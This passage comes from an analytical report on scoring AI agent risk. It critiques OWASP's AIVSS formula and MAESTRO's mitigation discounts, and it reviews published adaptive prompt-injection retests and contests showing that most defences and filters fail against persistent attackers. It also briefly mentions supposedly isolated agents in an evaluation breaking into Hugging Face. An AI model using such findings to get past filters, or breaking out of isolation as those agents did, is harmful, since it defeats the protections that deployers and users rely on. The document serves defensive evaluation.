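Two teams could run a first test with little effort by independently scoring the same 20 agents from the same documents, then publishing how often they agreed on each factor and how often they placed an agent in different quadrants. At least 47 of the 100 agents score no more than 0.2 below a boundary, so the teams could often disagree on the quadrant.

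Testers could validate the attack-surface rating by running the same prompt injections against a sample of agents and checking whether those with higher ratings fail more often. To test the sandboxing claim, they could run identical attacks on OpenClaw and NemoClaw and compare what the attackers managed to read, change or send out. This would measure how much at least one sandbox reduces what attackers can do.

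It is harder to establish whether the scores predict compromises in use. Someone would need to freeze the ratings, count successful attacks on each agent over the following year, and record how many companies used it, for what, and with which settings. Without the number of users, a popular agent could look dangerous because more people had installed it. Testing blast radius would also require records of losses, because a leaked email and a deleted production database each count as one compromise.

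AIRQ raises a factor by up to 2 points after a real incident, so comparing current scores with past incidents would partly test the scores against their own inputs, as with EPSS and the KEV catalogue. A test of whether a score predicts incidents can use only those that occur after the pipeline sets the score.

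## OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System and its discount for mitigations

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores individual weaknesses in an agent, such as a way to plant false information in its memory, whereas AIRQ rates the agent as a whole. AIVSS starts with the weakness's CVSS score and raises it according to how much freedom the agent has. It then reduces the result by a fixed percentage if the organisation has mitigations (OWASP's word for controls).

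Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 of AIVSS, which appears to be the latest, on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP published it jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) after more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5. Huang leads the project and also contributed to AIRQ, and two of AIRQ's authors, Neelou and Polyakov, contributed to AIVSS. If AIVSS and AIRQ agreed about an agent, their agreement would therefore not be independent evidence.

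### From a CVSS score to an AIVSS score

The assessor first scores the weakness with CVSS 4.0. OWASP rules out version 3.1 scores because the two versions are not directly comparable, so neither of EchoLeak's published scores can be used. The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. The table's last column comes from OWASP's tool-misuse example, in which an attacker gives malicious instructions to an internet-facing agent, which uses its code-generation tools to infect internal systems.

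| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Tool misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in production or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad, high-authority tools | 1 |
| Natural language | Accepts only structured inputs | Prompts directly drive tools and planning | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 |
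| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Highly variable, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Can take on other roles while running | 1 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Part of a complex network of agents | 1 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its tools or run code it writes | 0.5 |

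The ratings add up to 9. The next input is a threat multiplier, which is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 (the default) if exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. OWASP argues that turning a demonstration into a real attack on an agent takes negligible effort, because a prompt injection is often ordinary text and attackers can use AI to build a working exploit from a description. That is plausible, but EchoLeak was publicly demonstrated and none of its vulnerability records contains a report of exploitation.

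The full formula is:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor sum/10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The middle term, the "uplift", adds part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. The tool-misuse example has a CVSS score of 9.4, so the gap is 0.6 and the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52. With no mitigations, the formula's last factor is 1 and the score is 9.92, which rounds to 9.9.

This calculation counts some facts twice. OWASP tells assessors to judge the CVSS impact on other systems by everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents. In the tool-misuse example, the connection to internal development systems raises the CVSS score and also results in full ratings for tools and multi-agent links.

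### Ten examples before and after amplification

OWASP works through one example for each of its ten categories of agent risk, all with the default threat multiplier and no mitigations.

| Example | CVSS | Band | Factor sum | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | Critical | 9.5 | 10.0 | Critical |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | Critical | 9.0 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | Critical | 6.5 | 9.7 | Critical |
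| Access control violation | 8.7 | High | 8.0 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | High | 8.0 | 9.4 | Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | High | 7.5 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | Medium | 7.5 | 9.2 | Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | Medium | 7.5 | 8.9 | High |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | Medium | 6.5 | 8.3 | High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | Low | 6.5 | 7.1 | High |

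CVSS puts three of the examples in the Critical band and spreads the rest over the other three bands. AIVSS puts seven in Critical and three in High. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so the seven Critical examples tie. An attack that leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply (9.2) has the same priority as one that uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive (9.3). This is another case of range compression, caused here by the amplification.

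Amplification barely changes the order of findings in OWASP's own examples, although OWASP writes that it can significantly reshuffle them. It breaks the tie between the two weaknesses at 9.4 and swaps cascading failures with identity impersonation, but both members of each pair end up in the Critical band.

The formula compresses scores because, before the mitigation factor, an AIVSS score is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. When the factor sum is 9 and the threat multiplier is 0.97, the weights are 0.127 and 0.873. Even a CVSS score of 0, which means no impact at all, would then lead to an AIVSS score of 8.73. The goal-manipulation weakness, in which an assistant gives inaccurate answers, has a CVSS score of 2.1. With the same factor sum and multiplier, it would score 9.0 and count as Critical.

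This also affects OWASP's advice on what to fix. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, because patching the weakness alone would not lower the AIVSS score much. That is probably good advice for prompt injection, which often has no patch. But OWASP's reason comes from how the formula is built. Goal manipulation would still score 6.3 with a CVSS score of 0, even though a team that had removed the weakness would have no vulnerability left to score.

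Small disagreements over the factors matter most when the CVSS score is low. The goal-manipulation example has a 1 for self-modification because the agent updates its own goals, but under the rubric, a 1 is only for agents that can alter tools or control flow, or generate and run code. A stricter assessor could choose 0.5, which would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.7 and the band from High to Medium. OWASP says teams should act on a change like this.

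The scores in the examples also don't always measure the same thing. In the supply-chain example, natural language gets a 0 because the attack is in a software library, although the rubric bases this score on whether language drives the agent.

### What a mitigation takes off

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or ineffective mitigations, 0.83 for "partial" ones and 0.67 for "strong" ones. It multiplies the whole score:

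| | None or weak | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.9 (Critical) | 8.2 (High) | 6.6 (Medium) |
| Goal manipulation | 7.1 (High) | 5.9 (Medium) | 4.7 (Medium) |
| Highest possible score | 10.0 (Critical) | 8.3 (High) | 6.7 (Medium) |

The last row means that a partial mitigation keeps any weakness out of the Critical band, and a strong one lowers any weakness to Medium or below. All ten of OWASP's examples would be rated Medium with strong mitigations.

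OWASP requires strong mitigations to be effective, validated and consistently enforceable under real conditions, but it sets no minimum reduction in attacks. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 test attacks succeed against an undefended agent. One control cuts this to 2,500 and another cuts it to 5. If the organisation has validated both controls and can enforce them, each can receive the factor of 0.67, and the tool-misuse score is 6.6 either way. An attacker who gets ten independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success against the first control and a 0.5% chance against the second.

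A score of 6.6 also puts the strongly mitigated tool misuse below the unmitigated goal manipulation at 7.1. The team would then deal with an assistant's inaccurate answers before an attack that can take over internal systems. This order makes sense if the control stops 99.9% of the attacks that used to succeed. If it stops half, the takeover is probably still more urgent.

OWASP says the mitigation factor has a minimum of 0.67 because no mitigation can fully eliminate the residual risk from the agent's amplifying factors. That is a good reason for a minimum above zero, but it would support 0.1 just as well. It also applies only to the agentic part of the risk, while the mitigation factor reduces the CVSS score too. For tool misuse, the agentic uplift is about half a point, but a strong mitigation removes 3.3 points, which puts the result well below the CVSS score of 9.4 that OWASP describes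 as the "baseline risk floor".

The rules for partial mitigations are less strict, covering those that are incomplete, hard to enforce reliably, or "not validated against realistic misuse/adversarial conditions". A company could therefore install an untested mail filter on its customer-service agent, claim the 0.83 multiplier and take every finding out of the Critical band. OWASP's explanation of the default conflicts with this, because it tells assessors to assume no mitigation unless they can demonstrate effective, validated ones. A careful assessor would follow the explanation, but a vendor that wants a lower score can cite the table.

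The difference could also affect how much testing an agent gets. OWASP suggests that a committee use the scores and its own judgement to classify each system as high, moderate or low risk before release, and that this class determine whether the system needs additional attack testing. An untested filter could lower the agent's risk class, so that nobody runs the tests that would have shown whether the filter works.

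Restricting the agent can lower the score much less than adding an untested filter does. If a person had to approve every action in the tool-misuse example, the autonomy rating would fall from 1 to 0 and the score would fall from 9.92 to 9.87, which still rounds to 9.9. An assessor might also count the approvals as a mitigation, but the scoring rules don't address whether one measure may both lower the autonomy rating and qualify for the mitigation discount.

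### Ordinal scores made by arithmetic

OWASP states that the scores are ordinal and that users should not average them across findings. It also describes the 0.67 as a provisional value that the project chose by consensus and will adjust as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

The formula breaks the rule against averaging ordinal scores. It divides the sum of ten ordinal factor ratings by 10, which treats the step from 0 to 0.5 as equal to the step from 0.5 to 1 and gives self-modification the same weight as tools. AIVSS also subtracts the CVSS score, which is ordinal too, from 10 and multiplies the difference. OWASP's own matrix lists only autonomy, tools and natural language as "high-impact" factors for tool misuse, but the formula doesn't use that matrix.

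The web tool *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* avoids such arithmetic for this reason. It sorts findings first by whether an assessor has confirmed the relevant agent risk, and then by CVSS band. Relabelling the scores doesn't change the order, but the tool oddly places a Medium flaw linked to a confirmed risk ahead of a Critical flaw linked to a risk that nobody has evaluated.

One could still defend AIVSS, as Stevens defended averages of ranks, if its order proved useful in practice. The nearest thing to a check is a December 2025 survey of the project's contributors, who consistently ranked access control violations as the most severe of the ten risks, followed closely by critical systems interaction and goal manipulation. Among the worked examples, those three come joint third, seventh and last, respectively. The survey therefore offers little support for the formula, though the comparison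 is loose because the contributors ranked whole categories, while each example is a single scenario, and the goal-manipulation scenario is mild.

OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal", although the respondents had worked on the scheme. The average ratings of the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the scale. OWASP takes this narrow spread as support for a weighted score with many factors, but its formula applies no weights to its ten factors. The spread could equally mean that the respondents disagreed, since averaging opposite opinions also gives results near the middle.

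### MAESTRO's discount for the same control

MAESTRO is a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance for finding the threats to an AI agent, and OWASP suggests using it before scoring with AIVSS. A guide to it, MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology*, reduces risk by another fixed multiplier:

Effective risk = risk level × (1 − implementation status)

The risk level runs from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) and comes from a matrix of severity and likelihood. The implementation status is 0 if there is no mitigation, 0.5 if the mitigation is incomplete, untested or has known gaps, and 1 if it is fully deployed, tested and operational. A critical threat with a partial mitigation therefore scores 2, the number for a medium risk.

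| State of the control | AIVSS discount | MAESTRO discount |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0% | 0% |
| Incomplete or untested | 17% | 50% |
| Deployed and tested | 33% | 100% |

A team that followed both documents could give the same filter a discount of 33% in one spreadsheet and 100% in the other. Neither percentage comes from a test of the filter. MAESTRO has a scale for a mitigation's effectiveness, from low to high, but the scale is for deciding which mitigation to buy and isn't part of the formula. A fully implemented mitigation of low effectiveness can therefore bring the effective risk to zero. The guide limits this with an instruction to enter 0.5 if the mitigation covers only part of the threat.

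An assessor can also count the same control twice. MAESTRO defines likelihood as the probability of exploitation "given current controls", so the assessor may already have lowered the likelihood because of a filter before entering the filter's implementation status.

The guide explains what its result means more clearly than AIVSS does. It separates effective risk, which teams use to decide what to fix first, from residual risk, which belongs in the risk register. It warns that a threat with an effective risk of 0 can still carry residual risk, for example if the mitigation depends on a vendor continuing to maintain a software library.

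### Data for a measured discount

To replace either discount with a measurement, a team would first need to run the same attacks on the same agent with and without the control, including attacks designed with knowledge of the control. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the complete defence reduced successful attacks to about 12% of their original number.

Putting that percentage into the AIVSS formula would not be enough. Multiplying 9.9 by 0.12 gives 1.2, which is in the Low band, but the result has no clear meaning because an AIVSS score isn't proportional to the number of successful attacks. Multiplying MAESTRO's levels, which run from 1 to 4, has the same problem. The team could instead multiply its expected number of successful attacks by 0.12.

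To calibrate the mitigation factor, OWASP would need to know what happened to the agents after their assessment. Suppose many organisations reported findings that scored 9.9 before a strong mitigation and 6.6 after it. If attackers exploited those findings about as often as unmitigated findings scoring 6.6, and did about as much harm, 0.67 would be the right factor. If the frequency and harm were closer to those of unmitigated findings scoring 4.0, the factor should be about 0.4. The calculation would also have to allow for how long each agent was in use and how many people attacked it.

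OWASP's template for sharing assessments has fields for the CVSS answers, the ten ratings, the threat multiplier and the mitigation factor. It has no fields for which mitigation the organisation used, how many attacks someone tested it against, how many succeeded or whether an incident followed. An organisation could type these details into a free-text description, but descriptions from different organisations would be hard to combine. OWASP could easily add the fields. It could also introduce finer steps for the mitigation factor without changing the template, which already accepts any value from 0.67 to 1.0.

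### A provisional scale and a decision tree

There is still a good case for publishing AIVSS before the data exist, because companies are deploying agents now and would each invent their own scale without a shared one. The security vendor Spektion (2026) argues that accurate scoring depends on what an AI tool can do and access, not only on whether it has a listed flaw, and the ten factors at least require assessors to consider both. A shared scale is also easier to test. Researchers could compare CVSS with EPSS only because thousands of flaws already had CVSS scores, which also began as expert judgements.

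This argument holds only if organisations record outcomes alongside scores and nobody uses the provisional numbers for more than a rough ordering. An organisation could reasonably use the factors as a checklist and report both the unmitigated and discounted scores, so that readers can see how much a "Medium" rating depends on the 0.67 mitigation multiplier.

OWASP is also working on decision trees based on SSVC, which lead from a few categories to a recommended priority. It intends teams to use them together with the severity bands. An unfinished draft, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, asks three questions:

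- Is there no known exploit, a public one, or active exploitation?
- Is the agent a constrained "copilot", a "specialist" with autonomy in one domain, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems?
- Would the effects of a compromise be contained, significant or critical?

Each of the 27 combinations of answers leads to one of four priorities: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. Because the tree lists every combination, there is no arithmetic, and people who disagree with a result can argue about that one row.

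The tree and the formula give different weight to evidence of attacks. In the formula, moving from a public exploit to active exploitation raises the threat multiplier by only 3%. In CERT/CC's draft tree, the same change raises the priority for eight of the nine combinations of answers to the other two questions. Moving from no known exploit to a public one nearly doubles the multiplier but raises the priority for only three of the nine combinations. If OWASP adopts the draft as it stands, a team using both methods could see a finding's priority rise sharply when attacks begin, even though its score barely changes.

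The draft has no question about mitigations, so a control affects the priority only if it changes one of the three answers. The customer-service agent would probably be a specialist with a well-known method of attack and significant effects, which makes its priority out-of-cycle. If the company limited the agent to the current thread, the effects might become contained, which would lower the priority to scheduled. A mail filter would leave the priority unchanged, whether it stopped half of the attacks or nearly all of them.

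## Defences retested by attackers who adapt

A mail filter may stop nearly all the attacks in its developer's test, but only half of those a determined attacker sends. Developers often test with a fixed set of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attempts to get past the particular defence.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to retest twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

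Some defences add instructions to the model's prompt, and some train the model on examples of attacks. Others use a separate filter or run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The researchers, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. Their results show that the defences can fail, but don't rank them.

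The automated attackers tried a text on the defended system, observed the result and revised it. One had up to 800 tries per scenario. Another, which learned by trial and error, had 32 sessions of five tries for each test case. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence would fail, not how much effort that would take.

They tested eight of the defences in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, travel and chat messages. The table shows the seven that a company can add to an existing model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack columns give the share of 80 scenarios in which an attack worked. The median covers only the scenarios where the adaptive attacker succeeded.

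| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median tries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
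| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MetaSecAlign, the other defence tested in AgentDojo, is a model trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Among the remaining four defences, attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

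Spotlighting barely helped Gemini even against the fixed attack. Nasr and colleagues also mention a fixed-attack success rate as low as 1% for defences of this type, which matches their result for Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign. That low rate is mostly due to the MetaSecAlign model, which had a rate of only 5% without Spotlighting.

PIGuard has the greatest measured control strength in the table, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. A company using it would lose almost half of the agent's useful work, and a persistent attacker would still succeed in most scenarios.

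The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of them, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it pits a crowd against a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one beat the search with 75% and the other two did worse than the search. However, a system that reads a public mailbox can also face a crowd of attackers.

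The contest also shows that a success rate depends heavily on what is counted. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, but the automated search got past MELON in 89% of its scenarios with the same model. The 0.4% is a share of individual submissions, many of them from inexperienced people, while the 89% is a share of scenarios in which the attacker could try up to 800 times. For the mailbox agent, the 0.4% might be a fair guide to the risk from a casual attempt, and the 89% to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying and learn from the results.

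### Earlier tests and public contests

Government testers had found a similar gap nine months earlier. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), describes tests of an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was then among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. Testers from the US and UK institutes developed new attacks on some of the tasks in one AgentDojo environment, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

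The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about a company's setup. In a separate test of five harmful goals, making 25 attempts at each goal raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

Public contests test models against far more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded, and every model failed on every type of target behaviour.

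Attacks hidden in outside data, such as documents or log entries, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The mailbox agent faces hidden attacks. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single attack made a model break its rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, and ten attacks were enough for nearly all the behaviours on most models.

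### Results from 2026

Newer models resist attacks better in the contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

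Attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a prompt injection benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, according to Anthropic's system card, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 20.8% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

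Other tests from 2026 are less encouraging. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected injections that a browser agent had met on real websites. They first tried each injection as they had found it, then let an automated attacker revise it, with a limit of 64 attempts per task. They ran 1,024 tasks on each of seven models, including these five:

| Model | Injection as found | After revision | Revised, to change the answer | Revised, to change files, messages or other data |
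|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Testing with unrevised injections misstates the models' risk and ranks them in the wrong order. GPT-5.5 looks four times as safe as Sonnet 5 against these injections, but it is more than twice as vulnerable once attackers revise them. A team choosing a model by its fixed-attack rate could therefore pick the weaker one, even if it used the rates only to rank the models.

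Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's contest succeeded against recent Gemini models. They then built an attacker from 16 cooperating AI agents that shared a limit of 320 attempts. This attacker succeeded in 34% of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, and in at least 90% against each of the other six.

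The researchers switched off the defences that operate outside the model, so the 34% is not the rate for Google's finished products. The attacker's goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous actions may resist harmful goals better.

### Why reported strength fails to carry over

A fixed set of attacks may be too weak to show whether a defence works. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who tested a new filter on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack would measure an attack success rate of 0% even if the filter did nothing.

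Developers can also tune a defence to the attacks in the test. StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers all rely on training with example attacks, and all three failed against attacks outside those examples. The contest organisers share successful attacks with the companies whose models were broken, which should help those companies improve. But if a later model resists the same attacks, it could be more resistant in general or only to attacks its developer has already seen.

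Adaptive tests can also overstate a model's security when the attacker is weak. Kurakin and colleagues gave three weaker Gemini models 150 tries per scenario against Gemini 4 Argon, and none succeeded. With the same number of tries, Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios.

*RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence and tests it with an adaptive attack tool, avoids this mistake. For most configurations of the defence, the tool never found a promising attempt to improve on. The paper does not report these runs as evidence of robustness, because the tool might simply have failed.

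Repeated attempts widen the gap further. Chen and colleagues compare one try of the original injection with up to 64 tries in total, so some of the increase may come from more tries rather than better wording. VentureBeat cites an outside test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn conversations.

Finally, results change with the model and its configuration. Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 alone range from 0% to 63%:

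| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Computer use with extended thinking | 0% |
| All attempts in the 2026 contest | 0.5% |
| Successful contest attacks on any model, replayed | 2.5% |
| Contest behaviours with at least one success | 35.1% |
| Strong attacks, with 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% |

The figures in the last row come from Anthropic, and press coverage leaves their setting unclear. VentureBeat, which also reports the 0% for computer use, describes them as results in coding environments, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark. The mailbox agent neither writes code nor controls a screen, so none of the five rows gives a success rate for it.

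Retests of the same defence can disagree too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of defences on Qwen3-4B, a small model. The highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, well below the 71% to 96% that Nasr and colleagues found. The attackers differed, and a small model may sometimes find an attacker's instructions too difficult to carry out, which a tester could mistake for resistance.

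### When one attack defeats several controls

Suppose the company puts two filters in front of its mailbox agent, and each misses 10% of injection emails. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and expect 1% to get through. That is correct only if the filters fail independently, so that an email that fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the second. With 1,000 injection emails, the possibilities include:

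| Relationship between the failures | Filter A misses | Filter B also misses | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| Half of A's misses also fool B | 100 | 50 | 5% |
| The same emails fool both | 100 | 100 | 10% |

Filter B misses 100 of the 1,000 emails in every row, so its individual test result can't show which row applies. If the same emails fool both filters, the second one adds nothing. (The combined rate could also be below 1% if each filter tended to catch what the other missed.)

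Filters are likely to fail on the same attacks. Many of the successful texts in the tests by Nasr and colleagues looked harmless, and a filter could not have flagged them without also flagging many ordinary messages. Filters trained on similar collections of known attacks are likely to share this weakness. An adaptive attacker also looks for emails that get past both filters and sends more of them. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined.

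Their tables also report results for MELON combined with MetaSecAlign. No fixed attack got past the combination, but the adaptive search succeeded in 84% of scenarios. It had succeeded in 96% against MetaSecAlign alone and in 95% against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which MetaSecAlign is based. Combining the defences helped a little, but far less than the result against fixed attacks suggested.

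Different AI models share weaknesses too. Chen and colleagues found that 284 of their 1,024 tasks (27.7%) led to a successful attack on all seven models. If the models had failed independently at their measured rates, this would have happened for only about 12.4% of tasks. The attacker revised the injections separately for each model, so the result shows that the same tasks were hard to defend, not that one text defeated all seven models. Dziemian and colleagues tested identical texts by replaying the contest attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Asking a second model to check the first one's work may therefore protect less than the two models' separate failure rates imply.

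*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recommends combining detectors that rely on different kinds of evidence, such as a message's origin and its wording. This should make shared failures less likely, but two such detectors can still fail on the same email. A team can check for this by sending the same attacks through both detectors and counting how many get past both, then letting testers adapt their attacks to the combination.

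*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* tested its layers together, so for the attacks in that test, its final rate of 8.7% doesn't depend on assuming that the layers fail independently. AIRQ adds up points for each control and doesn't account for whether one attack could defeat several controls.

### Laboratory attackers and real ones

One reply to these results is that laboratory attackers have advantages real ones lack. Participants in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search each filter's confidence score. A stranger who writes to the mailbox agent would probably see only its replies.

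The low success rates of the unrevised injections in *BrowseSafe++* support this reply, since they suggest that many current attackers don't adapt much. But Chen and colleagues found the injections by collecting pages that a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged, so they would have missed any that escaped both, and those may be the most dangerous. Attackers could also put in more effort as companies give agents more valuable access.

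A defence that eventually fails can still force an attacker to make more tries. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of tries in successful searches from 13 to 46. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract confidential information from models over up to 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour lasted between 247 and 277 rounds. An attacker can easily send 50 or even 250 emails, but doing so gives the company more chances to notice the attacker and block the sender. The extra tries help the company much less if nobody is watching, or if the attacker can practise on a copy of the agent.

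Limits outside the model can do more because they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. In the same study, a filter on the model's output let no leaks through in 15,000 attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan their actions before reading any outside text, because their attacks would have been certain to fail in most scenarios. Their finding that all twelve defences failed therefore doesn't cover every kind of defence. They caution that agents that plan first can do only a limited set of tasks. A mailbox agent, for example, usually has to read a message before it can decide what to do.

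Another approach is to check each action against a set of permissions before the agent can carry it out. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* examines one such system, Progent. Progent's developers attacked the part that uses a language model to update the permissions, and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Those rates are low for adaptive attacks, but the developers were testing their own defence.

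Letting the mailbox agent reply only to the original sender would not be enough on its own, because the sender may be an attacker whose injection could make the agent include another customer's messages in its reply. Also restricting the agent to reading the current thread would keep those messages out of reach even if every injection succeeded.

These limits also have to work in practice. The company can test them without first finding a prompt injection that works. A tester could control the agent's actions directly, try to read another customer's thread and send a message to an outside address, and see whether the system blocks both. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

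## Scores built from attack tests and code evidence

A team comparing dozens of products usually wants one score for each, so attack success rates like those in the retests are awkward to use. Several schemes now build such scores from test results or from files in a project's code. Other people can check this evidence more easily than an analyst's rating, but someone still has to judge how much each result should count.

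### RiskRubric

RiskRubric grades AI products partly by attacking them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) describes the grades as a measure of residual risk based on structured attacks. RiskRubric calculates its scores from impact, likelihood and attack success rates, whereas the Alliance's earlier method multiplies four ratings and leaves out the likelihood of an attack.

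The first version, launched in September 2025, covered only AI models. The Cloud Security Alliance tested each of more than 40 models with over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 adversarial prompts, and reviewed its documentation. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced that the second version would also cover AI agents and MCP servers, which offer tools and data to AI models. The second version tests agents on whole tasks, so it can catch failures that testing the model alone would miss.

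Several steps lead from the attacks to the final grade, and only the first produces a measurement:

| Step | Result | What the number records |
|---|---|---|
| Run the attacks and count successes | Attack success rate | A measured share, valid for that test |
| Combine the rate with likelihood and impact | Risk score | A rank, unless likelihood is a frequency and impact an amount of harm |
| Normalise the results | Scores on a common scale | A rank, because equal steps in two tests need not mean equal harm |
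| Weight the six pillars | Score from 0 to 100 | A rank that depends on the chosen weights |
| Apply thresholds | Grade from A to F | A rank with fewer levels |

The second step multiplies likelihood by the success rate, which makes sense if likelihood means the chance that someone tries an attack. If an assessor's likelihood rating already allows for how often the attack works, the calculation counts the attack's chance of success twice.

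Promptfoo, a security company, publishes a simpler conversion in *Risk Scoring*. Each type of vulnerability gets up to 4 points for its assigned impact and up to 4 for its measured success rate, scaled linearly. On this scale, a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% adds at most 0.2 points, although it doubles the expected number of successful attacks. Although the success rate is measured, Promptfoo chose the 4-point maximum and chose to add the two parts.

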